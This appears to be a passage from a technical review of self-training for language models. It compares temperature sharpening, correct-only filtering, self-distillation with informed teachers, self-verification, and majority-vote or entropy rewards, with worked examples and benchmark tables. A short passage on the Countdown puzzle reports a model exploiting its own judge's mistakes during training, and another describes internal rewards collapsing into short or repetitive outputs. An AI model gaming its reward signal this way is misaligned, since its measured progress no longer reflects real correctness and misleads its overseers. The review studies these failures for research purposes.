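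These methods mostly sharpen a model's output, whereas Apple trained five of its six models on flattened distributions, so the methods' success does not show that a decoder would match SSD. The methods also do not always improve results. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with α = 4 on Qwen3-4B-Base, using problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.75%, compared with 13.33% for greedy decoding and 9.58% for ordinary sampling at T = 0.6. On 90 older problems, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.00%, below greedy decoding's 11.11%. Power sampling also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

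## The view that lasting improvement needs a signal of quality

Temperature and truncation depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Suppose the model gives tokens A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 in two contexts, but the right token is A in the first and B in the second. Any combination of temperature, top-k and top-p produces the same target distribution in both contexts, so a setting that raises the probability of A in the first also raises it in the second, where A is wrong. Favouring likely tokens can still help on average, but no sampling setting can identify the contexts where the most likely token is wrong.

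Shared parameters can correct some isolated errors, but they also spread mistakes where the model is mostly wrong. Critics of unchecked self-training therefore expect at most a one-time gain from what the model has already learned. To keep improving, the model would need a signal that shows which of its confident outputs are correct.

### Training only on correct answers

The most direct signal is a test that discards wrong samples. Huang and colleagues write the resulting target as the model's own distribution conditioned on success:

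q(y) = p(y) r(y) / ρ

Here r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ρ is the model's total probability of answering correctly. If B is the only correct token in the running example, ρ is 0.25 and the target gives B a probability of 1.

| Token | Original | Top-2 target | Correct-only target | Gradient, top-2 | Gradient, correct-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.706 | 0 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
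| B | 0.25 | 0.294 | 1 | −0.044 | −0.750 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Top-2 truncation and the correct-only method push C and D down equally hard and differ only in how they treat A. Under the ideal fit, top-2 raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 29%, but it also raises the chance of A, which remains the model's greedy choice. The correct-only loss starts at −log ρ, or 1.386 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.163 nats for top-2. The correct-only loss has the same form as the support gate, with the set of correct answers in place of the most likely tokens.

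With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reinforcement learning gradient for a problem has the same direction as the gradient from correct samples alone, but is ρ times as large, where ρ is the probability that the model's sample is correct. Problems the model rarely solves therefore get little weight. Filtering also favors easy problems if it keeps every correct sample, because easy problems yield more correct samples. Keeping one correct sample per problem reduces this bias.

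Huang and colleagues also derive an ideal update that raises the average reward, with a penalty to limit the KL divergence from the current model. With a penalty weight of 1, this update doubles B's probability to 0.50 and cuts every other token's by a third. If several answers are correct, their probabilities rise by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. The update doesn't change a model that already gives only correct answers, whatever their proportions. Sampling noise can still shift those proportions, and Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that holds them in place.

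Filtering by correctness predates Apple's recipe. STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples reasoning and a final answer from a model, then trains it on the samples with correct answers. ReST-EM, from 2023, repeats a similar cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. Both methods require the model to succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of including a correct one. Light and colleagues explain that when the model fails a problem, STaR gives it the answer as a hint, keeps the new reasoning if it reaches that answer, and trains on it without the hint.

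### Feedback and explanations

Removing the hint creates the learning signal. The model writes the text with the answer in its prompt and is then trained to produce the same text without the answer in the prompt, so the two distributions differ. If the hint stayed in the prompt during training, the model would be fitting its own samples in the context where it produced them, and the average gradient would be zero.

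In a method Light and colleagues published in September 2026, a coding agent attempts a task, receives feedback and explains an important decision it made. The model trains only on the explanation, with the task, attempt and feedback kept in its context. The feedback can therefore change what the explanation says without pushing the model's weights in any direction on average. The main systematic push should come from sampling at a temperature of 0.9, which slightly sharpens the distribution of explanations. Discarding overlong explanations and using samples that are one update old could have smaller effects.

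The scores are compatible with this reading. On SWE-bench Verified, the explanation method reached 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for reinforcement learning and 47.0% for the unverified baseline sampled at temperature 1. All three started from the same model and used the same 767 tasks. The method's lead over the baseline is 11 tasks out of 500, which could be due to chance. The baseline also used a fixed set of old attempts, while the method collected new ones. A version of the method that also used fixed data scored 48.0%, only five tasks ahead of the baseline. Removing the final test verdict from the context left the method's score at 49.2%, although the agent could still see the output of tests it had run itself.

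Light and colleagues present other evidence that explanations help the agent distinguish good actions from bad ones. After ten updates, 32% of correct steps in old attempts had become more likely, compared with 21% of incorrect ones. With reinforcement learning, the figures were 44% and 45%. Sharpening could produce the same pattern as explanations if the model was already more confident in its correct steps.

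They also trained on single tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, success rates reached 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. A model with a constant success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 attempts in a row about a third of the time, so the first result in particular doesn't show that the model learned something new.

### Teachers that have seen a solution

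On-policy self-distillation makes fuller use of the difference between contexts. The model acts as the student and answers a question, while a copy acts as the teacher and is given the same question with a correct solution. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. If the solution uses B, the teacher gives B a high probability even though A is more likely under the student.

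One cost is lower diversity, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show. They study teachers whose example solution is usually one of the student's own correct answers. The optimal student is proportional to

p0(y) exp( E[i(y)] / (1 + β) )

Here i(y) is the logarithm of the factor by which the example changes the probability of y. E is the average over the possible examples, and β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the original model.

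Suppose B and C are both correct, with their usual probabilities of 0.25 and 0.10. The example is then B five times out of seven and C the other two. If seeing an answer triples its probability and leaves the other's unchanged, then with β = 0 the ratio of B to C rises from 2.5 to 4.0, because B is the example more often. The ideal reinforcement learning update would keep the ratio at 2.5.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on a task where Qwen3-1.7B had to find paths through a graph. Over three seeds, self-distillation did well on single attempts, but extra attempts solved few additional problems, and its paths were less varied than those from reinforcement learning. It solved none of the harder graphs, where some of the usual routes were blocked. On science questions, it also had the better pass@1, but its pass@k levelled off early.

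Another drawback is a change in the style of reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" in a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 mathematics problems. Without help, the model scored 30% and used 182.5 of these words per answer. With the full solution in its context, it scored 98% and used 8.8, and its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

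They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind, with no solution in the prompt.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Correct answers written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Correct answers written with the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on correct answers did not guarantee improvement. It changed performance little when the answers were written without help, and severely damaged it when they were written with access to the solution. Kim and colleagues argue that the model learned to write as if it already knew the answer, and so no longer detected errors in its reasoning. Length is a possible confounder, because the answers written with the solution were also much shorter and may have left out useful steps.

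An experiment in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of expressed doubt. Two Qwen models were told not to express uncertainty, wrote solutions without seeing the answers, and then trained on 800 correct solutions. Their scores on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%. The direction matches, but on a 30-problem test the drops are only two and four problems.

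The damage did not occur in chemistry, where self-distillation with a solution shortened answers and improved scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that confident reasoning works when training covers a narrow range of tasks but fails on unfamiliar tasks.

*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing the informed teacher with a deliberately bad one. The model writes itself an instruction to reason carelessly, and training penalises the tokens that this instruction makes more likely. If the instruction raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.75 and lowers that of every other token, only A is penalised. The method can therefore distinguish A from B without being given the correct answer, provided that the careless choice is wrong. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion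 parameters, respectively.

### A model that checks its own answers

*Self-Verified Distillation* uses the model itself as the filter. For each candidate solution, the model infers the question from the solution and compares it with the real one, checks for factual and logical errors, and assesses whether the solution is complete and correct. A candidate must pass every check, and each check can run several times.

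The method only helps if the model is better at judging answers than at choosing them. Suppose B is right, and the model accepts B 80% of the time and each wrong token 20% of the time. B's share of the training data rises from 0.25 to 0.57. But if the model also accepts A 80% of the time, because the error that made A likely also affects its judgments, the shares become 0.68 for A and 0.28 for B, which is almost the same as with top-2 truncation.

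The table shows the change in Qwen3-4B's score, in percentage points, after training on unfiltered and self-verified data from the same question sets.

| Benchmark | Unfiltered | One candidate, checks run once | Eight candidates, checks run five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +10.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +6.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | +5.3 | +4.3 | +9.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +1.2 | +3.1 | +1.5 |
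| LiveCodeBench v5 | −2.1 | +1.3 | +3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | −1.1 | +1.9 | +4.4 |

The case for filtering is clearest in programming. The study tested nine combinations of candidates and checks. All nine beat unfiltered data on LiveCodeBench v5, and eight did on v6. The evidence is much weaker in science, where unfiltered data beat six of the nine on GPQA Diamond. The large gain on AIME 2026 also depends on the settings, since it was 1.7 points with eight candidates and three rounds of checks instead of five.

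The size of the gain also depended on how solutions were filtered. In mathematics, checking only correctness raised scores on the two test benchmarks by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full set of checks. Training on every accepted solution also gave 4.9 points, while keeping only the first accepted solution to each question gave 8.4. Keeping one solution per question stops easy questions from dominating the data, though it also removes near-duplicates.

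The same checks work without training. When the original model generated up to eight solutions to each test problem and checked them, it scored 68.0% on AIME 2026, close to the trained model's 69.3%. The original model could therefore already achieve much of what training added, but it took up to 168 calls per problem instead of one.

These results do not show that filtering would improve Apple's recipe, because the unfiltered data, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, is a poor substitute for SSD's data.

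### Votes, confidence and entropy as rewards

Other methods compute a reward from the model's own outputs and their probabilities. In majority voting, the model answers a question several times and the most common answer earns the reward. Other rewards favour answers the model wrote with high probability or low entropy. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this sharpening, a shift towards the responses the model itself rates most highly. It can help because a model may be able to recognise a good response that it would rarely produce by ordinary sampling. Low-temperature decoding is a rough way of finding such responses.

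Sharpening cannot correct a preference that is wrong from the start. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that an ideal update with a majority-vote reward multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. In the running example, A wins the vote. With β = 1, its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80 after one ideal update and 0.92 after two, while B's falls from 0.25 to 0.12 and then 0.05. He, Zuo and colleagues also prove that an answer's probability approaches 1 if it keeps winning the vote and each step makes it more likely.

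In their experiments on about 17,000 mathematics problems, training with majority voting at first worked as well as training with correct answers. Later, the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell. He et al. tested five internal rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that all five produced early gains followed by decline. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

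Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found a similar pattern with three of these rewards. Most scores improved for about 20 steps and then declined. For Qwen2.5-3B, most of the early gain came from formatting. The number of MATH500 answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 260 to 288, but the number of correct answers in any format fell from 291 to 289. For step 40, the paper gives a total of 235 correct answers, but its category counts add up to 261.

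Models already trained to follow instructions gained little in *No Free Lunch*, perhaps because they had less formatting to learn and started with lower entropy. Most of the models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait" as training went on. This resembles the loss of doubt that Kim and colleagues found, even though here no teacher had seen a solution.

Collapse is not inevitable: He and colleagues saw none within 600 steps when they trained on 128 problems or fewer, though training on 512 or more did collapse. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, also stayed stable when trained on the full set.

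Some of the gains did not depend on correct rewards. He and his colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was wrong, and its scores rose on two mathematics benchmarks. In another test, training on six problems with mostly wrong rewards led the model to solve two others. This is less surprising because the same kind of training, applied directly to those two problems, had already corrected the model's answers.

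Checking is more promising where it is much easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, a model must search for an expression that combines given numbers to reach a target, but checking an expression takes only simple arithmetic. In experiments by He and colleagues, models were rewarded for solutions that they judged correct themselves, and accuracy rose without the collapse seen with an entropy reward. The judge's agreement with the true answers dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit the judge's mistakes, and then recovered. Compilers and proof checkers have the further advantage that their standards do not change as the model does.

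### The case for training without correct answers

The main argument against this view is that Apple's models improved without a quality signal, in one case even after training on mostly broken programs. The 32 problems with wrong majority answers also support this argument. In both cases, training changed general tendencies in ways that helped on other problems, so the training answers did not need to be right.

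SSD has only one round, so it also avoids the loop in which internal rewards collapse. But a single round cannot show lasting improvement, and single-attempt accuracy fell when Long and colleagues ran a five-round loop with similar settings.

SSD could also prepare a model for group-based reinforcement learning, in which the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If SSD raised the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 10%, the chance that a group of eight attempts contained both successes and failures would rise from 34% to 57%. The experiments in *Internalize the Temperature* give this idea some support, but they flattened the model's distribution in a different way, and nobody appears to have tested SSD itself as preparation for reinforcement learning.

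No one has published the most direct test of whether correctness matters to SSD. Researchers could sample programs with Apple's settings, run them against tests, and train copies of the model on equal numbers of passing, failing and unselected programs for the same problems. If the copy trained on failing programs improved as much as the one trained on passing programs, correctness would not explain the gain. A second round of sampling and training for each copy would then test whether the one trained on passing programs keeps improving after the others have stopped.
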